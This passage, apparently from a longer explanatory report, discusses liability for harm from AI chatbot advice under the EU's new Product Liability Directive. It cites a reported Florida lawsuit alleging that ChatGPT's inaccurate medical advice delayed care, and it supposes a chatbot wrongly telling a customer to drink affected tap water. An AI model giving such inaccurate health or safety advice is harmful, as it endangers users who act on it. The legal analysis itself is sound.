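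The EU's new product liability rules are more relevant to physical harm. They cover stand-alone software, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put them into national law, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence, as a lawyer explains in Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*. The rules apply to products that reach the market after that deadline. An older assistant is covered only if a substantial modification or update brings it under the new rules, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). The directive treats software as a product but not information as such, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong answer about tap water is a software defect or just bad information.

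American courts are starting to consider harm from general chatbots' health advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A customer whom ChatGPT had wrongly told to drink the water would face similar questions of proof. The customer would also be suing a company that has no duty to supply the water or to know which street is under a notice.
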